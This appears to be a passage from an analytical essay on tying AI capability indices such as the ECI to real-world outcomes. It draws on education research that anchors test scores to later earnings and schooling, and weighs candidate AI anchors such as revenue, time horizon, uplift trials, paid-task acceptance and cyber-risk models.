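Setting a risk threshold requires an estimate of harm, and several researchers have tried to derive one from benchmark scores. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues treat capabilities as indicators of risk, not measures of it. Their pilot study gave experts information from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and asked them to estimate the probability that an attacker with AI help would succeed. They considered the method promising but in need of improvement.

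SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, built a fuller version with nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model divides an attack into steps. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimate how AI with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. A computer then draws values from these estimates many thousands of times and combines them to give a range of possible losses.

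To see how such a model estimates risk from capability, suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and fails if any stage fails. The whole attack then succeeds 3.1% of the time. The last column assumes 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success.

| Change | Chance of overall success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | $31 million |
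| One stage rises to 90% | 5.6% | $56 million |
| All five stages rise to 60% | 7.8% | $78 million |

The total gain in log-odds across the five stages is about the same in the second and third rows (2.2 and 2.0), but spreading the improvement evenly adds nearly twice as much danger as concentrating it in one stage. Even perfect performance at one stage could only double the risk, because most attacks would still fail at one of the other four. A model with a very high score on one hacking test can therefore be less dangerous than a model that is slightly better at everything.

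The number of attacks can matter as much as their quality. If cheap AI doubled the number of attacks without improving any stage, expected damage would rise to $62 million, more than if one stage were raised to 90%. Attackers can also retry. With three independent attempts at each stage, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and the whole attack succeeds 51% of the time. Raising each stage to 60% would then increase overall success to 72%, a gain of 21 percentage points, compared with five without retries. An estimate that ignores retries can therefore be badly wrong about both the danger and the effect of a better model.

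The results depend on the experts' estimates, and small errors in those estimates multiply. If every stage estimate is too high by a factor of 1.2, the estimate for the whole attack is too high by a factor of 2.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate for the whole attack is typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because the same experts estimate several stages and probably share assumptions about AI. Language models playing experts may share even more assumptions, so close agreement among the models is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

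Benchmarks also stop being informative while risk is still rising. Cybench was one of the two tests behind SaferAI's estimates, and Epoch found that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it. A risk model based only on Cybench would produce about the same risk estimate for Mythos Preview and every stronger successor. If a harder test replaced it, the experts would have to make new estimates about models that may be unlike any they have seen attackers use.

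Estimates for cyberattacks can improve with experience. Banks and software companies see many attempts, so an estimate that 3% of attacks of a certain kind succeed can eventually be checked against real data. There is no such record for biological attacks carried out with the help of advanced AI. Experts' estimates for those could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no one would find out unless a disaster happened.

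Estimates of relative risk are more reliable than estimates of absolute risk. In the five-stage chain, raising the chance of success at every stage by a fifth multiplies the overall risk by 2.5, whether each stage starts at 50% or at 10%. A company can therefore be somewhat wrong about how hard an attack is and still be right about how much a new model multiplies the risk. But a risk threshold limits absolute risk. The same increase takes an attack's chance of success from 3.1% to 7.8% in the first case and from 0.001% to 0.0025% in the second, and a company that doesn't know which case it faces can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

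## How have human test scores been tied to outcomes in later life?

Education researchers have long faced the same problem with children's test scores. Scores rank pupils, but ten extra marks may matter far more, or far less, for a weak pupil's future than for a strong one's. Some economists address this with outcome anchoring, which replaces each score with the adult outcome it predicts.

### From marks to money

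Let s be a test score and Y an outcome such as yearly earnings. The anchored score is

A(s) = average Y among people who scored s

Suppose that people who scored 20, 30 and 40 at school earn an average of $20,000, $22,000 and $40,000 as adults. The two ten-point gaps then correspond to earnings differences of $2,000 and $18,000. Anchoring keeps the pupils in the same order but makes the second gap nine times as wide as the first. A(s), the average adult earnings of people who scored s, is an impact curve for people. Renumbering a scale can make any curve straight, and using A(s) as the scale does the same, but it bases the new numbers on measured outcomes.

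Anchoring test scores to later outcomes can change whether one child appears to be catching up with another. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) give an example in which children who score 10, 12 and 13 go on to complete an average of 11, 11.3 and 12 years of education, respectively. Over a year, Billy's score rises from 10 to 12 and Sally's rises from 12 to 13. The gap between them halves from 2 points to 1, but the gap in their predicted education grows from 0.3 years to 0.7.

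### A gap that depends on the scale

Bond and Lang turned to anchoring test scores to later outcomes after studying a disputed finding about American schools. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had reported that Black children start kindergarten modestly behind white children in reading but fall much further behind by third grade, at about age nine. That conclusion rests on the assumption that a point gained in kindergarten is comparable with one gained three years later.

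Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, tested how much this assumption mattered. Using reading scores from two national surveys, they searched by computer for scales that kept the children in the same order but made the Black-White gap grow as little or as much as possible. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely all the children's scores are spread.

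| Scale | First survey (CNLSY), kindergarten to third grade | Second survey (ECLS-K), kindergarten to third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 to 0.06 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.75 |

In the first survey, the same answers on the same tests are compatible with a gap that almost disappears and with one that grows more than tenfold. The scales that produce these two results are extreme, with almost no difference between most neighbouring scores and a large jump at a few of them. But such scales would be reasonable if all that mattered at that age were whether a child could recognise letters, recognise words or understand a sentence.

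Bond and Lang also looked for the scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On these scales, the gap in the first survey shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19, but the gap in the second still grew by 0.26, all of it after first grade. They concluded that the choice of scale probably produced all of the growth before the end of first grade and some of the growth after it. Predicting one test from another couldn't show how much of the later growth came from the scale, so they needed an outcome other than test scores.

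### Years of schooling as a ruler

In their later paper, Bond and Lang again used the CNLSY, which follows the children of women in an older national survey. They had test scores for 7,343 Black and white children, and knew how much education 3,853 of them had completed after age 22. For every score on each test in each grade, they calculated the average schooling of the children who had received it. They then gave that number to every child with the same score, including those still too young to have finished their education.

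The first results again showed a growing gap, but the growth came from measurement error. Black children's word-reading scores predicted 0.20 fewer years of education than white children's in kindergarten and 0.60 fewer in third grade.

A child's score depends partly on luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep. Children with very high scores have usually been lucky as well as able, so their later education is closer to the average than their scores suggest. Anchoring automatically allows for this by pulling each child's predicted outcome towards the average. That is right for predicting one child's future, but wrong for comparing large groups, in which good and bad luck cancel out. In the simplest case, the anchored gap between two groups is

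measured gap = r × true gap

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill instead of luck. If half the variation is luck, a true gap of one year looks like a gap of six months.

Bond and Lang estimated r with the help of earlier tests. Suppose children who did well on an earlier test complete one more year of education than children who did badly, but their anchored scores on the later test differ by only half a year. Luck on the later test had no influence on who did well on the earlier one, so it can't have created or hidden a difference between the two groups. The anchored scores must therefore be shrinking real differences by half, and the researchers can double them. This is how the correction changed the gaps, in years of predicted education:

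| | Kindergarten | Third grade | Seventh grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, uncorrected | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, corrected | 1.24 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Word reading, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Word reading, corrected | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

After the correction, the reading gap hardly changes between kindergarten and seventh grade. It had seemed to grow because noise in the tests, which was greatest for the youngest children, hid most of the gap at that age. When Bond and Lang combined three tests, the corrected gap averaged about 0.9 years throughout. Family income, the mother's education and a few other measures of children's early circumstances accounted for much of the gap, and in some cases all of it.

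The corrected figures are imprecise, especially for the youngest children. The 95% interval for the kindergarten reading gap runs from 0.17 to 1.68 years, so the gap could have grown or shrunk a good deal. The results do show that anchoring without correcting for noise can produce a trend that isn't there.

### Hidden skills and noisy tests

In *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010) anchored skills instead of individual test scores. They treated each child's cognitive and social or emotional skills as hidden quantities that tests and parents' reports measure with noise. They mainly expressed these skills in years of education completed by age 19, so that gains at age four and age twelve had a common unit. Their data covered 2,207 firstborn white children from the survey that Bond and Lang used.

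Researchers wanted to know when parents' efforts, such as reading aloud or taking a child to a museum, do most for later skills. In their basic model, the weight of these efforts in producing cognitive skill fell from 0.27 in the earlier stage of childhood to 0.03 in the later one. When they assumed the measurements had no error, the weight was 0.07 in the earlier stage, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 0.17 in the later one. Ignoring measurement error would therefore have shifted the advice on when to help children's cognitive development from the earlier stage to the later one.

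Researchers can disagree about how noisy a test is. Cunha and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in word-reading scores at ages five and six to skill, while Bond and Lang's correction for the same test in kindergarten implies a share of only about 31%. This may be because different reading tests taken at the same age agree closely, and Cunha and colleagues count that agreement as skill. Under Bond and Lang's correction, score differences that don't predict later education count as noise, and reading early may predict little about later education if most children soon learn to read anyway.

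The study also shows a limit of some anchoring methods. In the main estimates, predicted schooling is a straight-line function of the skill measures. This gives skills a meaningful unit, but it assumes that equal steps in measured skill add equal amounts of schooling, so it can't test whether they do. Testing whether equal steps have equal impact requires a model that allows the relationship to curve. Cunha and colleagues describe how to use such models, for example when the outcome is the probability of finishing high school.

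### A price for each question

Anchoring a total score can't separate two people who reached it by answering different questions. Nielsen (2019), in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality*, therefore anchored the individual questions. He used a survey of 11,406 Americans who had been between 14 and 22 years old in 1979, most of whom had taken a military aptitude test with 55 mathematics and 50 reading questions. For each subject and outcome, he estimated the weights that best predicted the outcome from all the answers together. For the logarithm of earnings, the equation is

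predicted outcome = w₀ + w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

Here D₁ is 1 if the person answered the first question correctly and 0 if not, and w₁ is that question's weight. If one question has a weight of 0.10 and another 0.01, two people who each get only one of them right have the same ordinary score, but the equation predicts about 9% higher earnings for the person who got the 0.10 question right.

A somewhat higher ordinary test score made almost no difference to the predicted chance of finishing college among people with low scores, but a large difference among people with high scores. The reverse was true for finishing high school. Few weak students are close to finishing college, and nearly all strong students finish high school, so score gains matter at different parts of the scale for the two outcomes.

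The logarithm of wages at age 30 rose almost linearly with the score, so equal steps multiplied wages by about the same factor and added more dollars at the top. If each step raises pay by 20%, someone earning $10 an hour gains $2 and someone earning $30 gains $6. A school that valued equal steps by their effect on high school completion would give priority to its weakest pupils, while one that valued them in dollars might favour its strongest. Anchoring provides no way to choose which outcome should count. As Bond and Lang point out, equal steps in temperature are equal in energy but not in pleasantness.

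People with the same ordinary score also had very different prospects. Among those about one standard deviation above average in mathematics, the middle 90% of predictions of college completion based on individual answers covered almost two standard deviations. Among those the same distance below average, the range was only about 0.2. Nielsen found that replacing the ordinary score with an anchored one often changed a person's rank by 10 to 20 percentile points or more.

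The choice of outcome also changed the gaps in scores between groups. The mathematics gap between white and Black people was 0.98 standard deviations on the ordinary scale, 0.81 when Nielsen anchored the questions to college completion, and 1.49 when he anchored them to lifetime earnings. Answers to the mathematics questions predicted the racial gap in wages at age 30 almost exactly, but they predicted only about half of the gap between people from the richest and poorest fifths of households, and less than a quarter of the gap between men and women. The test therefore misses much of what determines pay, however well the questions are weighted.

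*The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez, 2026) applied the method on a far larger scale. It linked about 12 million yearly records of Texas pupils who took state tests between 1996 and 2002 to their later earnings in the state's unemployment insurance data. Eighth graders who got a question right on the 1996 tests earned from roughly 10% to more than 50% more at age 25 than those who got it wrong, depending on the question. Most of that difference reflected general ability. With pupils' other answers and backgrounds held constant, a correct answer to an average question was associated with about 1% higher earnings.

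Weighting the questions by how well they predicted earnings increased the gap between white and Black pupils from about 0.55 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the gap between white and Hispanic pupils from 0.38 to 0.55. Black and Hispanic pupils had done worst on questions that predicted earnings well but counted for relatively little in the ordinary score.

### Late outcomes and changing jobs

Even with records for a whole state, researchers have to wait a long time for outcomes. The Texas study had earnings at age 25 for 9.1 million of its yearly records, but earnings at 35 for only 2 million. Earnings at around 40 usually indicate lifetime income better. The delay may not matter much for ranking the questions, since their values at age 25 correlated at 0.95 with their values at later ages. It matters more for estimating lifetime earnings in dollars. Nielsen's subjects were still in their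 late forties at the latest survey, so he had to project their later earnings from those of older men in 2005.

By the time students' later outcomes can be measured, employers may want different skills. Using wages from the 2000s and 2010s, Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that the most valuable mathematics skills tended to involve following set procedures, such as applying a formula in several steps. Skills more exposed to automation, by a measure that predates generative AI, also tended to be more valuable. A school that used these values to plan lessons in 2026 would be assuming that employers in the 2040s will pay just as much for work that machines may do by then.

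An outcome that a score predicts may also have other causes. In an invented example from Bond and Lang, children who know six letters when they enter kindergarten earn an average of $25,000 at age 45, and those who can already read simple passages earn $85,000. The $85,000 is what children with such skills usually earn after all the schooling and support they receive while growing up. Bond and Lang explain that the skills aren't worth $85,000 a year when the child is five, since no employer would hire a five-year-old.

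Teaching the first child to read early also wouldn't necessarily raise her earnings by $60,000. Children who read early may have parents who will also help with homework for the next ten years, and she would still lack that help. Nielsen similarly warns that his weights show how well a question predicts an outcome, not what would happen if someone learned the answer. A school that drilled pupils on the highest-weighted questions could raise their anchored scores without improving their prospects, much as a developer can raise a model's benchmark scores by training it for those tests.

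### From pupils to models

The formula for A(s) works equally well if s is an AI model's score and Y is the value of its work, and some of the difficulties are smaller for AI. A model's effect on a task can show up within hours or months instead of decades. Researchers can give a model the same test many times to measure how much its score varies by chance. They can also assign models to workers at random, as METR did in its pilot, whereas they can't randomly assign reading scores to children. Even then, the models may differ in speed and style as well as in score.

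The largest statistical obstacle to tying AI scores to outcomes is the small number of models. Bond and Lang had schooling data for about 1,500 children per test in most grades. If 15 of them share a score, and schooling among children with the same score has a standard deviation of just under two years, the average for that score is uncertain by about a year in either direction. That is as large as the gap they were measuring, and they could estimate the gap only by combining data from many scores. An AI researcher may have only one or two models at a given score, and often several models are versions of the same product.

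Weighting separate tests by their value is even harder. Nielsen estimated about 50 weights per subject from the answers of roughly 10,000 people. With 40 benchmarks and 26 models, infinitely many sets of weights would normally fit the outcomes perfectly, and most would be useless for predicting the next model's value.

Noise in test scores can also make a threshold look like a gradual rise. Suppose a model is worth $1 million a year to a company if its true capability is above 150, and nothing otherwise. If measured scores have a standard error of three points and true capabilities are evenly spread around 150, a model has about a 16% chance of being above the threshold if it scores 147 and an 84% chance if it scores 153. The average value therefore rises smoothly from about $160,000 to $840,000 between those scores, even though the true value jumps at 150. A smooth anchored curve is thus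 weak evidence against a threshold unless the scores are precise.

Rising adoption causes a different problem, because the highest-scoring models are usually the newest and more people use AI every year. Suppose spending on AI doubled each year only because more firms adopted it, while the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year. Anchoring the index to total spending would make it look as if every ten points raised spending by 64%, even if better models had no effect on it. Comparing models available at the same time would help, but it would leave even fewer models and a narrower range of scores.

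Price changes can shift the estimate in the other direction. If competition cuts the price of a model's work by 90% and customers buy five times as much of it, revenue falls by half. An anchor based on revenue would record this as a decline, even though the model is doing more work. Wages also differ from the value of a person's work, but they rarely fall by 90% in a year.

Finally, a pupil who learns bookkeeping has almost no effect on what bookkeepers earn, so researchers can treat the labour market as fixed when they compare pupils. But a model that learns bookkeeping can work for every company at once. The first model to do the job well might save a small firm $50,000 a year over hiring someone. Two years later, when many models can do it and bookkeepers charge less, a model with the same abilities might save the firm only $5,000 a year. Because the value of a point could change over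 time in this way, an anchored AI scale would need a date for its outcomes as well as for its scores.

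## Which outcomes could an AI capability scale be tied to?

Economists who anchor school tests can use earnings or years of education, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI models. A good anchor would rise as models become more capable, and it would mean the same in five years as it does today. Researchers could measure it within months of a model's release, and developers couldn't easily raise it without improving the model. It would also separate what a model can do from how many people use it. None of the main candidates does well on every count:

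| Anchor | Rises with capability | Keeps its meaning | Available soon | Hard to game | Separate from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of human ability | In large steps | Mostly | No | Fairly | Yes |
| Human working time | Yes, until the tests saturate | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Paid tasks accepted | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Uplift in trials | Usually | For a fixed task | Within months | Yes | Yes, with random assignment |
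| Revenue | Loosely | No | Yes | Fairly | No |

### Levels of human ability

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people on nine abilities used at work, each on a five-level scale. In the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and a system at level 5 reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales. They used test results where good tests existed, and expert judgement for abilities such as creativity and social interaction.

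The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and "knowledge, learning and memory". It rates them at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Language models only just reached level 3 in language because they made up information, reasoned unreliably and couldn't learn while in use.

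Human abilities change slowly, so level 4 should mean much the same in 2035 as it does now. The scales also cover physical skills, and a minister can understand the scales without knowing anything about benchmarks.

But the levels only rank systems, and a step on one scale may be much larger than a step on another. The OECD points out that AI stops making up information at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related skill, appears at level 3 of the critical thinking scale. The levels are also very wide. GPT-4o, which the experts put at the bottom of level 3 in language, scored about 129 on a 2025 version of the ECI. The best models had reached 174 by November 2026, and the language scale has only two more levels to cover that progress and any that follows.

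Each rating also describes the best system for one ability, so a single model may fall short of several ratings. Creativity is rated at level 3 because of systems like AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2. To anchor the ECI to these levels, the OECD's experts would have to rate models one by one. That would take time, and the OECD planned its first update of the ratings for the beginning of 2026, more than a year after the originals.

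*The OECD AI exposure measure* links the ratings to jobs by comparing the levels an occupation requires with the levels AI has reached. It calls the shortfall the AI Capability Gap. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, and that the OECD doesn't intend the measure as a forecast of job losses. If the total adds up missing levels, an occupation that needs two abilities one level beyond AI's reach has the same gap as one that needs a single ability two levels beyond. That would again assume that all steps are equal, which an anchor should help us test.

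### Hours of human work

The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, and it doesn't depend on anyone adopting the model. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours are also roughly linked to value.

METR's test on its own software showed that some people take far longer than others over the same task. Lewis suggests in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the time a person takes on a task rises exponentially with the task's difficulty minus the person's ability. If so, a more able person finishes every task in the same fraction of the time a less able person needs. If METR replaced its testers with people twice as fast, every two-hour task would become a one-hour task and every model's horizon would halve, even though the models had not changed. The number of doublings between two models would stay the same, so doublings depend less than hours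 on who the testers are.

The same idea could also explain why the time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis notes that each additional 6 percentage points on METR's set of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Models may therefore be improving steadily while the human times on the axis grow exponentially.

The time horizon is also only loosely linked to economic value. Coding agents changed how many programmers work around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, but Lewis sees no sign of this in the time horizon, which stayed on its trend. Someone who used the horizon to predict the value of AI would have missed the change.

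### Paid tasks that pass

The share of paid tasks on which a client accepts the AI's work is closer to what people care about. It accounts for the threshold at which work becomes good enough, and researchers can measure it as soon as a model comes out. The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring this share, and GDPval is a less demanding version. The main difficulty is deciding which tasks to include and how to weight them.

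The choice can decide whether an impact curve bends up or down. Imagine an economy with only clerical work and chip design, and three models with equal gaps between their index scores:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical tasks accepted | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Chip design tasks accepted | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Average, clerical work counting for 80% | 48% | 65% | 77% |
| Average, chip design counting for 80% | 12% | 20% | 53% |

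If clerical work counts for 80% because it employs more people, the first step adds 17 points and the second 12. If chip design counts for 80% because its buyers will pay more for AI, the first step adds 8 points and the second 33.

GDPx, the SemiAnalysis benchmark, follows the second approach. Kan and colleagues chose its fields by how valuable they expect the best models to be in them, rather than by share of GDP, and any field they left out has a weight of zero. They worked with 14 specialised suppliers to write the tasks. SemiAnalysis sells market research, so GDPx measures progress in the parts of the economy that a commercial forecaster expects to be lucrative. If the forecast is wrong, GDPx will have measured progress in the wrong fields.

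When GDPx launched on 1 November, Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12%. Its ECI score in October was 169. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% on GDPx and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%, and both had ECI scores of about 174. A difference of about five ECI points therefore came with a GDPx gain of about seven percentage points for Astra and four for Fable. The gap between Astra and Fable is about six of the 206 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

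Both models also have classifiers that block risky requests, and Kan and colleagues say these lower their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. They consider it defensible to rank the models with or without those fields. When a scale is anchored to an outcome, blocked tasks should count as failures if the aim is to predict what customers can get done, but not if the aim is to measure what the model could do without the classifiers. If blocked tasks count as failures, a developer could raise its model's score by loosening its safeguards.

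### Repeated trials

Trials that randomly assign people to different models are the best way to separate capability from adoption, because everyone in the trial uses the model they receive. METR's pilot with a fixed research task shows that such a trial is practical. To tie a capability scale to the results, someone would have to repeat the trial for each important model.

The payments to participants would be manageable. METR has paid programmers $50 to $150 an hour, so 100 people working eight hours each would cost $40,000 to $120,000 per model. If the typical spread in people's times is about 50%, a comparison of two models would have a margin of error of about 14% in either direction. The trial could then detect a speedup as large as the one in METR's pilot, but not show the shape of the curve. With three models, it could barely distinguish a first step that cut working time by 20% from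 a second that cut it by 36%.

Developers also stop serving old models, typically 16 months after release, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Researchers would therefore have to compare each model with the one before it and multiply the results. If each comparison had a 14% margin of error, the combined margin after five would be about a third. Developers could help by keeping a few old models available to researchers.

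Uplift also stops being a useful measure once a model can do the whole task alone. If a job took eight hours without AI and now takes one minute to request, the speedup is 480-fold. Halving that minute doubles the speedup but saves the person only 30 seconds. At that point, the cost and quality of the finished work would be better measures.

### Revenue per index point

The most ambitious proposal is to tie the scale to money. In August 2026, Epoch AI wrote that an acceleration in the ECI would be easier to interpret if the index translated directly into real-world impact. It hoped that an extra point at the frontier might translate into revenue. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because what people will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, though not how much capability they are getting.

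Suppose AI revenue triples in a year in which the index rises 14 points. The growth per point is

3^(1/14) − 1 = 8.2%

Recent growth has been faster. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. (Annualised revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, as Epoch AI's *AI Companies* explains.) The table repeats the calculation, always assuming that the index rose at 14 points a year:

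| | Growth in revenue per year | Growth per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3 times | 8% |
| Both companies, 2025 | 4.7 times | 12% |
| Both companies, January to August 2026 | 7.5 times | 15% |
| OpenAI, earlier estimate | 3.4 times | 9% |
| Anthropic, earlier estimate | 10 times | 18% |

In dollars, each index point corresponded to about $1.7 billion in added annualised revenue in 2025 and $8 billion to $9 billion in 2026. The 2026 estimate depends on how fast the index rose, and if it rose twice as fast as the calculation assumes, the 15% figure falls to 7%. The dollar figures therefore don't establish that points are worth far more at the top of the scale.

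According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues grew at very different rates, although both companies were selling models near the frontier. Anthropic started from a smaller base and was catching up. Their revenue figures also aren't fully comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic records everything the customer pays, while OpenAI records only its own share.

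Adoption is a larger problem. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would start using them. Revenue would then rise with no gain on the index, making the revenue per point infinite. They also think the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents reaching a critical level around the release of Opus 4.5, which would mean that a few points produced much of the growth.

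Revenue is the number of customers times the amount of work each one buys times the price per unit of work. If the number of customers doubles, each buys five times as much work, and the price falls by 70%, revenue triples. Better models may have attracted some of the new customers and extra work, but so may lower prices, advertising, better software around the model, or another year for people to discover what AI is good for.

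### What buyers pay for a better model

Comparing models on sale in the same week avoids part of this problem because they all face the same market. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest version of the buyer's choice, in which each buyer has a minimum quality and pays for a model only if it reaches that level. A step in quality is then worth more where many buyers' minimums lie close together. The theory also includes a function linking quality to price, which is linear only at one value of its curvature parameter.

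Zhang and colleagues estimated how buyers respond in practice. They used weekly data on 358 model versions sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. They measured capability with a statistical model much like the one behind the ECI, and fitted the equation

ln(share / outside share) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other factors

Here the outside share is the usage of free and unmatched models, and the other factors include speed and the developer's identity. The estimated θ is 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable has about 15 times the share of an otherwise similar model at the same price. Replacing the capability measure with the ECI changed θ by no more than 11%.

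The effect of a step depends heavily on what buyers use the model for. An increase of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share by about 20 in programming and by less than 2 in trivia. For all uses together, the factor fell from about 24 before May 2025 to 13 afterwards. An anchor based on these estimates would have to specify both the uses and the date. The equation also assumes that equal steps in capability multiply a model's share by equal amounts, so it can't show whether they do.

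Turning these shares into willingness to pay is harder. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that buyers would pay about 50 times as much for one more standard deviation of capability (e^(2.74/0.69), where 0.69 is the estimate of λ). Zhang and colleagues warn that this estimate of λ is probably too low if expensive models have advantages their data don't capture. If λ were 0.69, developers could earn more simply by raising prices, which suggests that buyers are more sensitive to price than the estimate implies. If λ were three times as large, the factor of 50 would fall to about 4.

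A model's market share also depends as much on its lead over rivals as on its own level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is set at 130 on the ECI, earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, even though its price and abilities hadn't changed. A typical frontier version loses half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and 96% in a year, mostly to newer models from other developers. But OpenRouter's customers can switch easily, and large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

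Posted prices give another estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by about 71% a year, almost entirely because cheaper new models arrive. If the best models gain 14 points a year while staying at the same price, a model 14 points behind them sells for 29% of their price, so each point adds about 9% to the price.

Competition strongly affects the price of AI models. Demirer and colleagues found that models equal to the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper by late 2025. Yet a summary from such a model still saves its reader as much time as it did in 2023. Prices reflect how scarce an ability is, which matters much more to the company selling it than to the person using it.

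### The wages of the time saved

Valuing AI's help at the wage of the person it helps avoids the problem of falling prices. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, did this for the International Monetary Fund using records of how people use Claude. For each kind of task, they multiplied the number of AI conversations by the hours saved per conversation and the hourly wage. For example, they estimate that changing existing software accounts for about 34 million conversations a week. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

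For 86 countries in February 2026, the estimated value of the time saved was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning $175 billion a year by June, about one-fifteenth as much. If both figures are about right, revenue captures only a small part of the value of the time saved.

The estimate is very uncertain. Fan and Nguyen had to guess how many conversations take place on all AI services, and other reasonable guesses give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Claude estimated the time saved, and the calculation credits every conversation with the full saving. That is risky, because programmers in METR's first trial took longer with AI. On the other hand, the data leave out companies that build Claude into their own software. The total is also not a gain in GDP, because people may not use the saved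 time to produce more.

The total has the same weakness as revenue when used as an anchor. It rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.7 trillion between November 2025 and February 2026, and growth in the number of conversations accounted for about 84% of the increase. The rest came from a different mix of occupations, since the estimated hours saved per conversation were stable. Hours saved per conversation would be a better anchor, provided researchers measured them in trials instead of asking the model to estimate them. Researchers would also have to hold the tasks constant, because people give harder jobs to better models.

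### One scale or several curves?

To build an anchored scale from several outcomes, researchers could first fix one dated version of the index and choose five or six models spread widely along it. They would then measure each outcome for all the models at the same time, using the same tasks, prices and tools, and randomly assigning any human participants to models. Repeated runs would show how much of each score is noise. Next, they would fit a curve for each outcome, without assuming it is straight, and test it on a model left out of the fitting. Finally, they would convert the outcomes into dollars and add them up. They would have to repeat the work every year or two with some of the same models to see whether the curves had moved.

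The final step is the most questionable. Take an invented company with 100 office workers, whose time costs $50 an hour, and 100 freelance projects a week at $600 each. Better models save each worker 2, 3 and then 3.5 hours a week, and deliver 1%, 5% and then 25% of the projects without human help:

| ECI | Staff time saved per week | Projects delivered per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | $10,000 | $600 | $10,600 |
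| 150 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| 170 | $17,500 | $15,000 | $32,500 |

Overall, the second 20-point step is worth about twice as much as the first, but it is worth half as much for office work and five times as much for projects. If the company had only 20 projects a week, the second step would be worth slightly less than the first overall, even with the same models.

Including expected harm in the total would make it even harder to interpret. A model that added $10 billion of useful work and $10 billion of expected harm would have the same net score as a model that added neither. The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk, and estimates of expected harm are far less certain than estimates of time saved.

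A single number is still convenient for a government or company that has to set a threshold or compare progress between years. The government or company could calculate that number from separate curves, using weights it is willing to defend in public. Nobody can recover the curves from the combined number alone.
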